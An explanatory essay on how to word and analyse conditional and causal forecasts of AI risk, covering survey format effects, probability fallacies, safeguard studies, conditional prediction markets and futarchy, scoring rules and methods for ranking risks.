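Researchers can ask about timing by naming a year and asking how likely the event is by then (the fixed-years format), or by naming a probability and asking for the year by which the event is that likely to have happened (the fixed-probabilities format). A consistent forecaster's answers would fit the same curve of probability over time in either format.

The best evidence that the answer format changes people's forecasts comes from the surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts has run since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to AI Impacts, half the respondents gave probabilities for 10, 20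 and 40 years ahead, and the other half gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% after 34 years in the fixed-years group and after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities group, or roughly 2057 and 2040. The published date of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight, because the researchers do not know which is more accurate.

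The 2023 result matches an earlier finding. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, analysed forecasts from 296 machine-learning researchers, most of whom answered in late 2019. The fixed-probabilities format made timelines 57% shorter. In a model that also included the respondents' demographic characteristics, format was the only significant predictor of when they expected human-level machine intelligence.

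One possible cause is that the fixed-probabilities format gives respondents no good way to answer "never". Someone who sees a 30% chance that machines will never do every task cannot honestly name a year by which the probability reaches 90%, but may feel obliged to write one. Zhang and colleagues note that the curve-fitting has the same problem, because their curves always reach 100% eventually. The fixed-years format has a different weakness, since the years listed may suggest to respondents what range is reasonable.

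Fixing the date also matters for conditional forecasts of risk because the total-probability rule combines probabilities of one event by one deadline. The rule does not work on dates, so a researcher cannot simply average a forecaster's median year if c happens and their median year if it does not to get their overall median year. A researcher who wants to know about timing can ask for probabilities at several fixed dates. For published results, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* advises against quoting only a median year and suggests giving two points, a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

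### All tasks and all occupations

The same surveys contain a larger discrepancy. Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every task, and also when they could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people ("full automation of labor"). An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation by the time they can do every task. In 2023, forecasts from the 1,714 people who answered about tasks reached a 50% chance in 2047, while forecasts from the 774 who answered about occupations reached it in 2116. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

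The gap persists in the latest round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, based on 1,580 respondents. The gap is now 56 years, down from 69, and the researchers still don't know why it is so large. The rounds can reasonably be compared, since Grace's *FAQ*, a note on the methodology, describes the surveys as very similar.

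Grace and colleagues consider several explanations for the gap. Only the question about tasks included the instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which makes its answer a conditional forecast. This could explain most of the gap only if respondents thought such a disruption very likely. The question about occupations came at the end of a series, after respondents had estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last. Thinking about the hardest cases may well have led them to give later dates.

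Respondents may also have read "automation" as machines actually taking over the jobs, although both questions included the words "Think feasibility, not adoption". This seems plausible because even specialists who study the survey make the same mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the occupations estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment".

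### A probability or a multiple

Conditional forecasts involve further choices. The arguments for each option are mostly arithmetical, and there is little experimental evidence. A researcher can ask Ana for P(U|c), which is 30%, or how many times as likely U would become given c, which is three.

Asking for a multiple has two advantages. People like Chloe, who won't give a P(U), can still answer, and changes in small risks become visible. In his interview, Karger says that a "yes" on the METR question would raise the sceptics' forecast in the adversarial collaboration from 0.1% to 1%. On a form that accepts only whole percentages, this tenfold increase would look like a move from 0 to 1.

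But respondents may choose different baselines, and Ana's factor is three or six depending on which kind of relative risk she has in mind. Averaging multiples can also produce impossible results. For one of their summary diagrams, McCaslin and colleagues multiplied the experts' average P(U), 17%, by the group's average relative risk. This method can fail badly in a mixed group. Suppose one forecaster would go from 50% to 75%, a factor of 1.5, and another from 1% to 10%, a factor of 10. Their average P(U) is 25.5% and their average factor is 5.75, so the product is 147%. Averaging the two conditional forecasts gives 42.5%. It therefore seems best to ask for P(U|c) as a probability and have the form display the multiple, so that respondents can catch mistakes.

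### One branch, both branches or every combination

Asking only for P(U|c) saves time but can leave unclear how much the forecast of U depends on c. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which superforecasters gave an 8% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. The report does not give a probability for those scenarios. If one person had given both figures, that person's probability for the scenarios could be at most 44%, since 18% of anything larger would exceed 8%. If it were 10%, the forecast without such systems would be 6.9%, only slightly below the overall 8%. If it were 40%, the forecast without them would be 1.3%, and the scenarios would account for nearly all of the 8%.

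With P(c) as well, the total-probability rule gives the missing branch:

P(U|not-c) = (P(U) − P(c)P(U|c)) / (1 − P(c)).

This works well when c is unlikely, but when c is likely, dividing by the small number 1 − P(c) magnifies every error. If Ana's P(U) is off by one percentage point, the calculated branch is off by 1.25 points when P(c) is 20% and by ten points when P(c) is 90%. For likely conditions, researchers should ask for both branches directly. They can then leave out P(U) and calculate it from the other three answers, which always gives a result between 0% and 100%. But asking for all four requires only one more answer and lets researchers see whether the answers contradict each other.

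Forecasting risk under several conditions at once is harder, because the risk given each condition separately does not determine the risk given all of them. Suppose Ana gives a second warning event, d, the same numbers as c, a 20% chance of happening and a 30% risk if it does. If c and d always happen together, the risk given both is 30%. If they are independent, 40 of her 1,000 futures contain both. Of the 100 futures that end in U, 60 contain c and 60 contain d, so at least 20 must contain both. The risk given both is therefore at least 20 out of 40, or 50%, and could be as high as 100%.

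Asking for every combination removes this uncertainty but requires many answers. To recover P(U) from the 16 combinations in FRI's follow-up survey, a researcher needs the probability of each combination and the probability of U given each combination, which makes 31 independent numbers. A reasonable compromise is to ask for separate conditionals first, then for combinations of only the two or three events that seem to overlap and matter most.

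### Reversed conditions, vivid stories and long lists

Ana could reasonably give three answers to the question "How likely is an AI catastrophe with a warning event beforehand?" Her probability that both the warning and the catastrophe happen is 6%. Her probability of a catastrophe given the warning, P(U|c), is 30%. Her probability that the warning came first, given a catastrophe, P(c|U), is 60%.

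Psychologists call confusing the last two the inverse fallacy. In a well-known example from 1982, the physician David Eddy reported that most doctors he asked gave a woman with a positive mammogram about a 75% chance of having cancer. The figures he had supplied implied about 8%. The doctors' answer was close to the probability of a positive test given cancer. The two conditionals are related by

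P(c|U) = P(U|c) × P(c) / P(U),

so they are equal only when P(c) and P(U) are, or when both conditionals are zero. For rare outcomes the difference can be large. Dan, the sceptic, has a P(U|c) of 10% and a P(c|U) of 50%. The lower limit on P(U) catches some reversals. If Ana mistakenly gave 60% for P(U|c), her P(U) would have to be at least 12%, and she said 10%. But if her true P(U|c) were 20%, the reversed figure would be 40%, which passes the test. Wording such as "Suppose c has happened. How likely is U?" is a better protection, since it puts the two events in order.

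The conjunction fallacy is the error of rating "A and B" likelier than A alone. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group gave an average chance of 0.14% to a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another group gave an average of 0.47% to a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break, even though any future with both events includes a break. The invasion supplied a reason for the break that the first group had not thought of. Conditional questions often supply such reasons. A detailed story can legitimately raise P(U|c), but answers that violate the lower limit on P(U), as Ben's did, are examples of the conjunction fallacy.

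Lists have a similar effect. In 1994, Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory to explain it. According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events, and each description brings to mind a certain amount of evidence, or support, written s. The judged probability that A rather than B is true is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Breaking an event down into the ways it could happen usually makes people judge it more likely, because the list reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked and makes each one more prominent. In one experiment, students estimated the probability that a random death was due to natural causes, and their mean answer was 58%. The mean answers for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, judged separately, added up to 73%.

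A survey that lists pandemics, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons as routes to an AI catastrophe will therefore tend to get a higher total than one that asks about catastrophe as a whole. The shorter question isn't necessarily more accurate, since people answering it may forget real dangers. Making the parts add up to 100% only partly helps, because a danger split into three items will still tend to get a larger share than the same danger listed as one. This is a serious worry with 16 combinations. When the only options are c and not-c, the theory predicts that the two answers add up to 100%, which is another reason to ask about few events. The late date that respondents gave for automating all occupations may reflect the same process in reverse, since the survey had first made them think of the jobs that stand in the way.

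### How a condition gets lost

A well-worded question is of limited use if people quote the answer without its condition. The abstract by Grace and colleagues gives a 50% chance that machines will outperform humans at every task by 2047 "If science continues undisrupted". VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports the 50% without that condition. Suppose a respondent agrees with the conditional forecast but sees a 20% chance of major disruption, which would lower the chance to 10%. Their unconditional forecast is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

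Summaries of forecasts also drop qualifiers from the outcome. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a wave of headlines about a 5% chance, according to researchers, that AI could wipe out humanity. The survey question also covered permanent and severe loss of human power, which people can survive. Grace and colleagues asked about such outcomes in several ways, and the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51% across wordings.

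FRI made a mistake of this kind when reporting results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. It had asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The experts' average answer was 23%, which FRI's report at first presented as the probability of rapid progress. But a forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" sees no chance that a majority will. FRI corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

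The panel's forecast for artificial general intelligence is an easy one to misquote. In April and May 2026, FRI asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panelists would agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. FRI then asked when this agreement would come, assuming that it came before 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% probability and, on that assumption, a median year of 2050. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the 80%. Multiplying by it gives a rough unconditional forecast:

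| Year | Chance by then, if agreement comes before 2100 | Multiplied by 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

By this reading, the chance of agreement by 2050 is 40%. It doesn't reach 50% until the middle column reaches 62.5%, which would be around 2057 if the chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065.

Even these figures are approximate, because 80% and 2050 are medians across people and may come from different people. For example, one member of a three-person panel might give an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, if it comes, a 10% chance that it comes by 2050. The second might give 30% and 50%, and the third 95% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, as in the real panel, and multiplying them gives 40%. But the panelists' individual forecasts for 2050 are 8%, 15% and 85.5%, so the true median is 15%. FRI could avoid the problem by multiplying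 each panelist's answers before taking the median. (The section on combining people's judgements covers other inconsistencies between medians.) The result would still be a forecast of when panelists agree that AGI exists, which may be later than when it first exists.

### A model question

The following question states its condition, dates and resolution rules. It uses the same definition of extinction as FRI, and the condition is invented.

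> The condition is met if, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030, an AI system takes actions that no person ordered and that kill at least 1,000 people within 30 days. Three assessors, named in advance, will decide by majority before the end of 2031, using published official investigations. If the evidence is unclear, the condition counts as not met. If the outcome below happens before 2031, the condition counts as met.
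>
> The outcome happens if, before 1 January 2100, the world population falls below 5,000, and this would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without the substantial involvement of AI in the year before.
>
> 1. How likely is the outcome, taking every possibility into account?
> 2. How likely is the condition to be met?
> 3. Suppose you learn that the condition was met, and nothing else about the future. How likely is the outcome?
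> 4. Suppose you learn instead that it was not met. How likely is the outcome?
>
> Answer in percentages, with as many decimal places as you need. The form will also show each answer as "1 in X".

Unclear evidence counts as "not met" because a third result, such as "void", would leave some futures covered by neither question 3 nor question 4. Early extinction has its own rule because no assessors would be left to apply the others. Questions 3 and 4 ask what a forecaster would believe on learning about the event. A condition that somebody could choose to bring about, such as a law or a safeguard, would need different wording. The questions also avoid the common phrase "imagine that it is 2031", which would assume that the respondent is still alive and so exclude every earlier extinction.

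## Asking what a policy or safeguard would change

Governments seldom restrict a technology that has caused no trouble, so news that they have adopted a safeguard is evidence that the technology has caused some. The news can therefore raise a forecast of catastrophe even if the safeguard works. Someone deciding whether to adopt the safeguard needs to know instead what the risk would be if they put it in place.

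### When a good safeguard looks harmful

Suppose that c is a law requiring independent safety tests before any company releases a powerful AI model, and U is an AI catastrophe that kills at least a million people by 2040. Eva, another invented forecaster, gives a 20% chance that advanced AI will turn out to be hard to control and an 80% chance that it will be fairly easy. She thinks the law would halve the risk in either case. But she expects governments to pass it in 75% of the hard cases, after some frightening incidents, and in only 12.5% of the easy ones. Her 1,000 possible futures look like this:

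| | Futures | Catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to control, law | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| Hard to control, no law | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Easy to control, law | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Easy to control, no law | 700 | 14 | 2% |

Catastrophe occurs in 31 of the 250 futures with the law, so P(U|c) is 12.4%. It occurs in 34 of the 750 futures without the law, so P(U|not-c) is 4.5%. Anyone who took the difference between these two numbers as the law's effect would conclude that the law nearly triples the risk.

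The comparison is misleading because AI is hard to control in 60% of the futures with the law but only 7% of those without it. To find the law's effect, Eva has to keep AI hard to control in 20% of her futures and easy in 80%, then compare the risk if all of them had the law with the risk if none did. The risk is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1% = 4.8% with the law and 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2% = 9.6% without it.

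Statisticians write the 4.8% as P(U|do(c)), using a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The "do" means that somebody brings c about from outside, whatever the circumstances. If w stands for the kind of world (here hard or easy), the two quantities differ only in their weights:

P(U|c) = Σ P(w|c) P(U|c, w)

**P(U|do(c)) = Σ P(w) P(U|c, w).**

The second formula is right only if w covers everything that affects both the law's chance of passing and the risk. P(U|c) can also make the law look better than it is. This happens if competent governments are the most likely to pass the law, because they will probably handle the rest of AI policy well too.

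Answers about interventions do not have to satisfy the total-probability rule. Eva gives the law a 25% chance, and 0.25 × 4.8% + 0.75 × 9.6% is 8.4%, but this does not contradict her P(U) of 6.5%. A researcher can still apply a weaker check. Imposing the law changes nothing in the futures where it would have passed anyway, and 3.1% of all her futures have both the law and a catastrophe, so P(U|do(c)) must be at least 3.1%. By the same reasoning, it can be at most 78.1%. Her P(c) and P(U|c) place the same limits on P(U).

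The question also needs a baseline. The law halves the risk compared with a world that never has it. But if a legislature does nothing today, the law may still pass later, so Eva's estimate of the risk is then her ordinary P(U) of 6.5%. Imposing the law lowers that estimate by only about a quarter.

### Wording the question as an intervention

The shortest fix is to add "assume that everything else is as you expect". Taken literally, this excludes some of the law's own effects. For example, the law might lead companies to delay risky releases, which could be most of its benefit. Forecasters may also picture only the most likely world. For Eva, that is a world where AI is easy to control, so she would answer 1% instead of 4.8%. Holding fixed only what happens before the law passes is safer.

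A researcher can instead specify who imposes the policy and why, for example "Congress passes the law in 2028 as part of a budget deal, for reasons unrelated to any AI incident". This scenario is easy to imagine, and the law's passage is no longer a sign of danger. But a Congress that passes a testing law as a bargaining chip may not pay for many testers. The forecaster may then be estimating the effect of a weakly enforced law in one country, without knowing what other countries do.

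Imagining that a lottery decides is the cleanest solution in theory. A random draw is equally likely to impose the law in hard and easy worlds, so P(w|c) equals P(w) and the two formulas above give the same result. Its weakness is that nobody passes laws this way. Forecasters have to guess whether companies would obey such a law, and whether governments could still pass it if the draw went against it. A question can settle both points:

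> On 1 January 2028, a random draw unrelated to AI decides whether the United States, the European Union and China adopt the testing law described above. Until then, events go as you now expect. Companies and courts treat the law like any other, and the law may change later events.
>
> 1. If the draw imposes the law, how likely is the catastrophe?
> 2. If the draw does not impose the law, and governments remain free to pass it later, how likely is the catastrophe?

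People may still, out of habit, take the law as a sign of danger. Researchers could test for this by giving half the respondents the lottery wording and the other half a plain conditional.

### The 2025 study of biological risk

The most detailed published attempt to forecast the effect of AI safeguards concerns biology. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) would change it. Of the experts, 59% said they knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. The Forecasting Research Institute summarizes the results in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the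 efficacy of safeguards*.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. Respondents then considered thirteen scenarios in which LLMs had reached a given level of ability. In one, a model matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median forecast rose to 1.5% in that scenario, and by similar amounts in some of the others.

The researchers studied safeguards by combining a capability and a policy in the same question. Respondents first assumed that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to carry out an advanced virology task. They then said how the risk would change if two kinds of safeguard were in place. One required developers to keep the most advanced models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and to protect the models against "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's refusals. The other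 legally required companies selling synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. In the 50% scenario, the median expert's forecast fell from 1.25% without the safeguards to 0.4% with both. In the 10% scenario, the two safeguards together also brought the forecast close to the baseline.

In the study by Williams and colleagues, the forecast risk falls from 1.25% to 0.4% with the safeguards, a drop of about two-thirds that removes roughly nine-tenths of the increase over the 0.3% baseline. The abstract mentions 1.5% before the fall to 0.4%, but the 1.5% is for a different capability, so the difference between those two figures is not the safeguards' effect. The forecasts don't show how much each safeguard would do alone. Screening orders for genetic material should also lower the risk from people who never use AI, so the remaining 0.1 percentage points above the baseline don't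 measure the danger that AI still adds.

Combining the two conditions avoids much of the problem in Eva's example. Her law looks harmful only when the comparison mixes hard and easy worlds. Among the hard worlds alone, the law cuts the risk from 40% to 20%. The researchers similarly compared worlds that were about equally dangerous, by fixing what AI can do before introducing the safeguards. Respondents might still assume that governments would make screening compulsory only after a narrow escape, which would make the safeguards look weaker than they are. The scenario is also slightly inconsistent, because AI that has enabled half of non-experts to do something must have been available to them, while the safeguards are supposed to keep such help from them.

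The virology test, by contrast, is treated as evidence, because a high score does not cause epidemics. The researchers wanted to know what people would believe if they learned the score, which would indicate how capable models are in general. Most participants did not expect a model to pass the test until after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched a group of top virologists by April 2025.

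If the experts had kept to their conditional forecasts, this news should have moved their median to about 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey built around a laboratory trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues found a median of 0.3% for a similar outcome in another panel. This is weak evidence that people don't update as they said they would, because the two panels may have had different views all along. Still, anyone basing a policy on the 1.5% should not treat it as the current risk merely because a model has passed the test.

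FRI describes the experts' and superforecasters' results as similar, though it gives separate medians only for the experts. It reports that both groups thought safeguards could substantially reduce the risk. In FRI's 2022 tournament, by contrast, similar groups differed eightfold on the risk of extinction caused by AI. Agreement was probably easier this time because the forecasts were about a smaller disaster only three years away.

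### Forecasts from 2026

Later studies have asked more about the speed of AI progress than about policies. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) survey of May and June 2026 compared catastrophe risk under slow and rapid progress. It included one policy question, about when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. That is a P(c), and FRI did not ask how such a restriction would change the risk. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, which did not count as a restriction on initial release because the models were already public. Forecasters asked about the effect of a "restriction" would need to know whether the term covers limits on initial release, suspensions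 of access to released models, or both.

A larger study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative did ask about mitigation. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes how 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three anonymous rounds in late 2025, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. They thought 18 of the risks were more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, under a broad definition that included losses of $100 billion. When they assumed cost-effective mitigations, their estimates fell for all 24 risks, but five stayed above 10% and none dropped below 5%. The five included power centralisation, and weapons and cyberattacks. A legislator can't do much with this result, because "cost-effective mitigations" could mean almost any set of measures, adopted by anyone.

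Language models can now produce conditional forecasts in bulk. The *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), publishes weekly forecasts of catastrophic risks from several models, including forecasts conditional on AI progress being faster or slower than expected. FRI hopes to use such conditionals to study policies too. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in an FRI test about a year before the post, models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not entirely understand what a conditional was. Experts consulted for the post expected gradual improvement, but thought models were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. The post lists truly causal forecasts as a separate open problem.

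### Betting on policies

Markets offer another way to collect conditional forecasts. In a conditional prediction market, people trade a contract that pays $1 if U happens, and the market cancels all trades and returns the money if c does not happen. Someone who buys at price x expects a profit of

P(c) × (P(U|c) − x),

because the trade counts only if c happens. The expected profit is zero when x equals P(U|c), so the price should settle there. Traders who shared Eva's views would price a catastrophe at about 12 cents if the law passes and 4.5 cents if it does not.

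The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use such markets to guide decisions, and he later called the government version "futarchy". Under futarchy, elected representatives choose a measure of success, traders bet on how each policy would affect it, and the government adopts the policy with the better price. A government that applied this rule to Eva's prices would reject a law that halves the risk.

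Critics have made this objection for over a decade. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) describes a hypothetical market on whether somebody will attack the United States with nuclear weapons if Hillary Clinton becomes president. Whether Kim Jong-Un still leads North Korea affects both her chances and the risk of attack, so the price does not measure the effect of electing her. The blogger Dynomight made the general case in *Prediction market does not imply causation* in 2022 and restated it more forcefully in 2025. One of the newer examples is a market on Tesla's share price if its board dismisses Elon Musk. Traders might think a new chief executive would do slightly better but still bet on a lower price, because a dismissal would suggest that the board's chair hates Musk enough to damage the company.

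Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the problem remains even if the market itself makes the decision, so that no hidden motive can influence it. The example uses two coins. Everyone knows that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The market flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 for heads, and refunds trades on the other. If the truth about B comes out before trading ends, the market will flip B only if it always lands heads, and buyers get their money back otherwise. A contract on B can therefore be worth almost a dollar, against 60 cents for A, although B is slightly less likely to land heads. Bolton Bailey later ran this as a real market, revealing B's nature a day before the close, and traders bid B far above A.

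Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts solves this as long as the market cancels trades below some price. Two traders might agree about everything that would happen if their bets went ahead, but disagree about how the coin would have landed in the cancelled cases. Every bet is then worth the same to both, so they offer the same price despite their different beliefs about the coin.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that prices in the coin examples are badly biased, but attributes this to the order of events: traders set a price, new information comes out, and only then does somebody decide. Years earlier, he had called this "decision selection bias" and suggested letting people with access to the decision-makers' information trade, and having the decision-makers announce the timing just before they decide, so that traders need not fear later news. Dynomight accepts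 that the prices in Bailey's market were right by the close, but describes a harder version in which the truth comes out, or the market ends, on a random day. Hanson would handle it by running a market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option.

A reader of Dynomight's post offers a narrower defence. The bias is largest for options the market is unlikely to choose, because their buyers risk little. Once an option is close to winning, people who think it overpriced have a reason to sell, so the market might still pick the best option even if its other prices are wrong. Dynomight replies that nobody has stated the assumptions under which prices would match causal effects. The dispute is also partly about what decisions require. According to *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, Caspar Oesterheld observed in 2017 that futarchy follows evidential decision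 theory, which ranks actions by how good the news of choosing them would be. Hanson takes no side on which conditional is right and asks only that traders and decision-makers use the same one.

Hanson's remedies seem workable for a company that picks a release date at a scheduled meeting. They look much harder to apply to AI legislation, because employees with confidential test results would have to be free to trade, and a parliament would have to vote before any more news arrived. Until somebody arranges this, it is best to follow Dynomight's advice and read conditional prices sceptically, as one piece of evidence, like observational statistics.

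### Why every option needs some chance

A separate problem arises when forecasters know their answers will determine the decision. Researchers normally encourage honesty with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. But only one policy goes ahead, so only the forecast for that policy can be scored. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) notes that an ordinary proper scoring rule does not produce truthful answers in this setting.

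Suppose a regulator has to choose between policies A and B. A forecaster believes that the chance of a serious accident is 40% under A and 90% under B. The regulator adopts the policy with the lower reported risk, then charges the forecaster a penalty equal to the squared error of the forecast for that policy. If the true chance is p and the report is q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

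An honest forecaster gets policy A adopted and expects a penalty of 0.24. The forecaster could instead dishonestly report a 95% chance of an accident under A, which would get policy B adopted and lower the expected penalty to 0.09. The penalty is lower because an accident under B is nearly certain and so easier to predict.

To prevent this, a decision market must choose at random and give every option a probability above zero. Yiling Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for strictly rewarding honesty, according to *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021). The favourite can still get most of the probability. Suppose the regulator adopts the policy with the lower reported risk 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time, and divides each penalty by the probability of the policy that was chosen. The probabilities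 then cancel out, and the expected total is the sum of the penalties for both forecasts, as if the regulator could try both policies. With honest reports, the expected total is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Reporting 95% for A raises the first term to 0.54 and the total to 0.63.

The randomness is also necessary. If an option has no chance of adoption, a forecaster can give a false forecast about it without penalty in order to steer the choice. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that forecasters don't need to know the exact probabilities, as long as they trust that none of them is zero. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* shows that, under certain conditions, the final choice need not be random if people report at the same time without seeing one another's answers, because their uncertainty about what others will say can serve the same purpose.

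A lottery would also remove the correlation problem, as Hanson and his critics agree, because a random choice of policy doesn't depend on how dangerous the world is. But the regulator must occasionally adopt the policy that looks worse. If the chance of this is 1 in 100, the forecaster's penalty when it happens is a hundred times the usual size, and a smaller chance makes the penalty larger still. Even a 1% chance of deliberately omitting a safeguard against extinction would be hard to defend. A regulator could more reasonably draw lots to decide which companies to inspect first, and ask forecasters how many incidents the inspections would prevent.

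## Ranking and comparing risks instead of giving probabilities

A regulator who can fund only one inspection programme needs to know which risk is greater, and may be able to tell without a probability for either. People are often surer of the order than of the numbers, because the same uncertainty can affect both risks equally. Chloe, who will not give a P(U), might put the chance of very powerful AI by 2040 anywhere between 10% and 90%. If it arrives, she sees a 4% chance that somebody uses it to cause a catastrophe and a 2% chance that it causes one by accident. Neither can happen without it, so her probability of catastrophic misuse is anywhere from 0.4% to 3.6%, but it is always twice her probability of a catastrophic accident.

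This advantage disappears when the two risks depend on different things. If existing chatbots were enough for the misuse but not for the accident, Chloe's uncertainty about powerful AI would affect only her estimate of the accident risk. A ranking also can't show whether even the greater risk justifies an inspection programme, because risks of 2% and 1% rank the same way as risks of two in a billion and one in a billion.

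### Rankings

A single ranking of 24 risks compares all 276 possible pairs. It also removes differences in how people use a scale, because someone who gives high numbers to everything can have the same ranking as someone who gives low ones. But a ranking doesn't show how far apart the risks are.

The study of 272 experts mentioned in the previous section, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), shows how much this matters. It ranked the 24 risks in two ways. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), and the researchers averaged the results. Every expert also chose the three risks that concerned them most. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, assuming no extra safeguards.

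| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | Experts naming it among their top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 3.49 | 16.6% | outside the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | outside the top five |

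Three risks tie for first in average severity when rounded to two decimals, and only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. The five risks differ more in their chance of catastrophic harm, but the 95% intervals for the most likely (16.9% to 26.4%) and the least likely (8.9% to 18.1%) still overlap slightly. Averaging severity also treats each step on the scale as equal, although "substantial" harm means up to 99 casualties and "severe" harm up to a million deaths. A numbered list of these five risks would suggest differences that the data do not support.

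The question about top concerns gave a different order. Disinformation and "loss of consensus reality" were among the top five, and overreliance on AI, which was 20th by severity, came eighth. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own fields may have seemed more salient, or that experts cared about things the severity scale didn't measure. The two rankings also drew on different groups of respondents. Between 34 and 163 experts rated the severity of each risk, so the severity ranking partly compares the views of specialists in different risks, who may be unusually worried about their own subjects. Everyone answered the question about top concerns, but it asked only which risks they were "most concerned about causing harm", so some may have chosen the most likely harms and others the worst.

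A top-three question also discards a lot of information, since a risk that everyone ranks fourth gets no votes. If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have appeared on about 12.5% of lists, so the most popular choice got only about twice as many votes as expected by chance. It would be clearer to ask experts to rank the risks by how likely each is to cause the same defined outcome by the same date, with ties allowed.

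### Choosing between pairs

Most people find it easier to say which of two risks is greater than to sort 24. A researcher can give each respondent a different handful of pairs and combine the answers into one score for each risk. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published in 1928 for rating chess players, and which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, list wine tasting, risk analysis and the development of language models among its other uses. If risk i has a positive score π_i, the probability that a respondent picks i over j is

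**P(i over j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).**

Suppose risks A, B and C have scores of 6, 2 and 1. Respondents should pick A over B 75% of the time, B over C 67% of the time and A over C 86% of the time. A researcher estimates the scores by finding the values at which each risk's expected number of wins matches its actual number.

The model makes strong assumptions. It gives each risk a single score, so the odds must multiply along a chain of comparisons. Here the odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, so they must be 6 to 1 for A over C. If only 60% of respondents pick A over C, no set of scores will fit all three comparisons. The model also treats answers as independent once the scores are known, which is doubtful when one person judges many pairs, because someone who fears A above everything will choose it every time.

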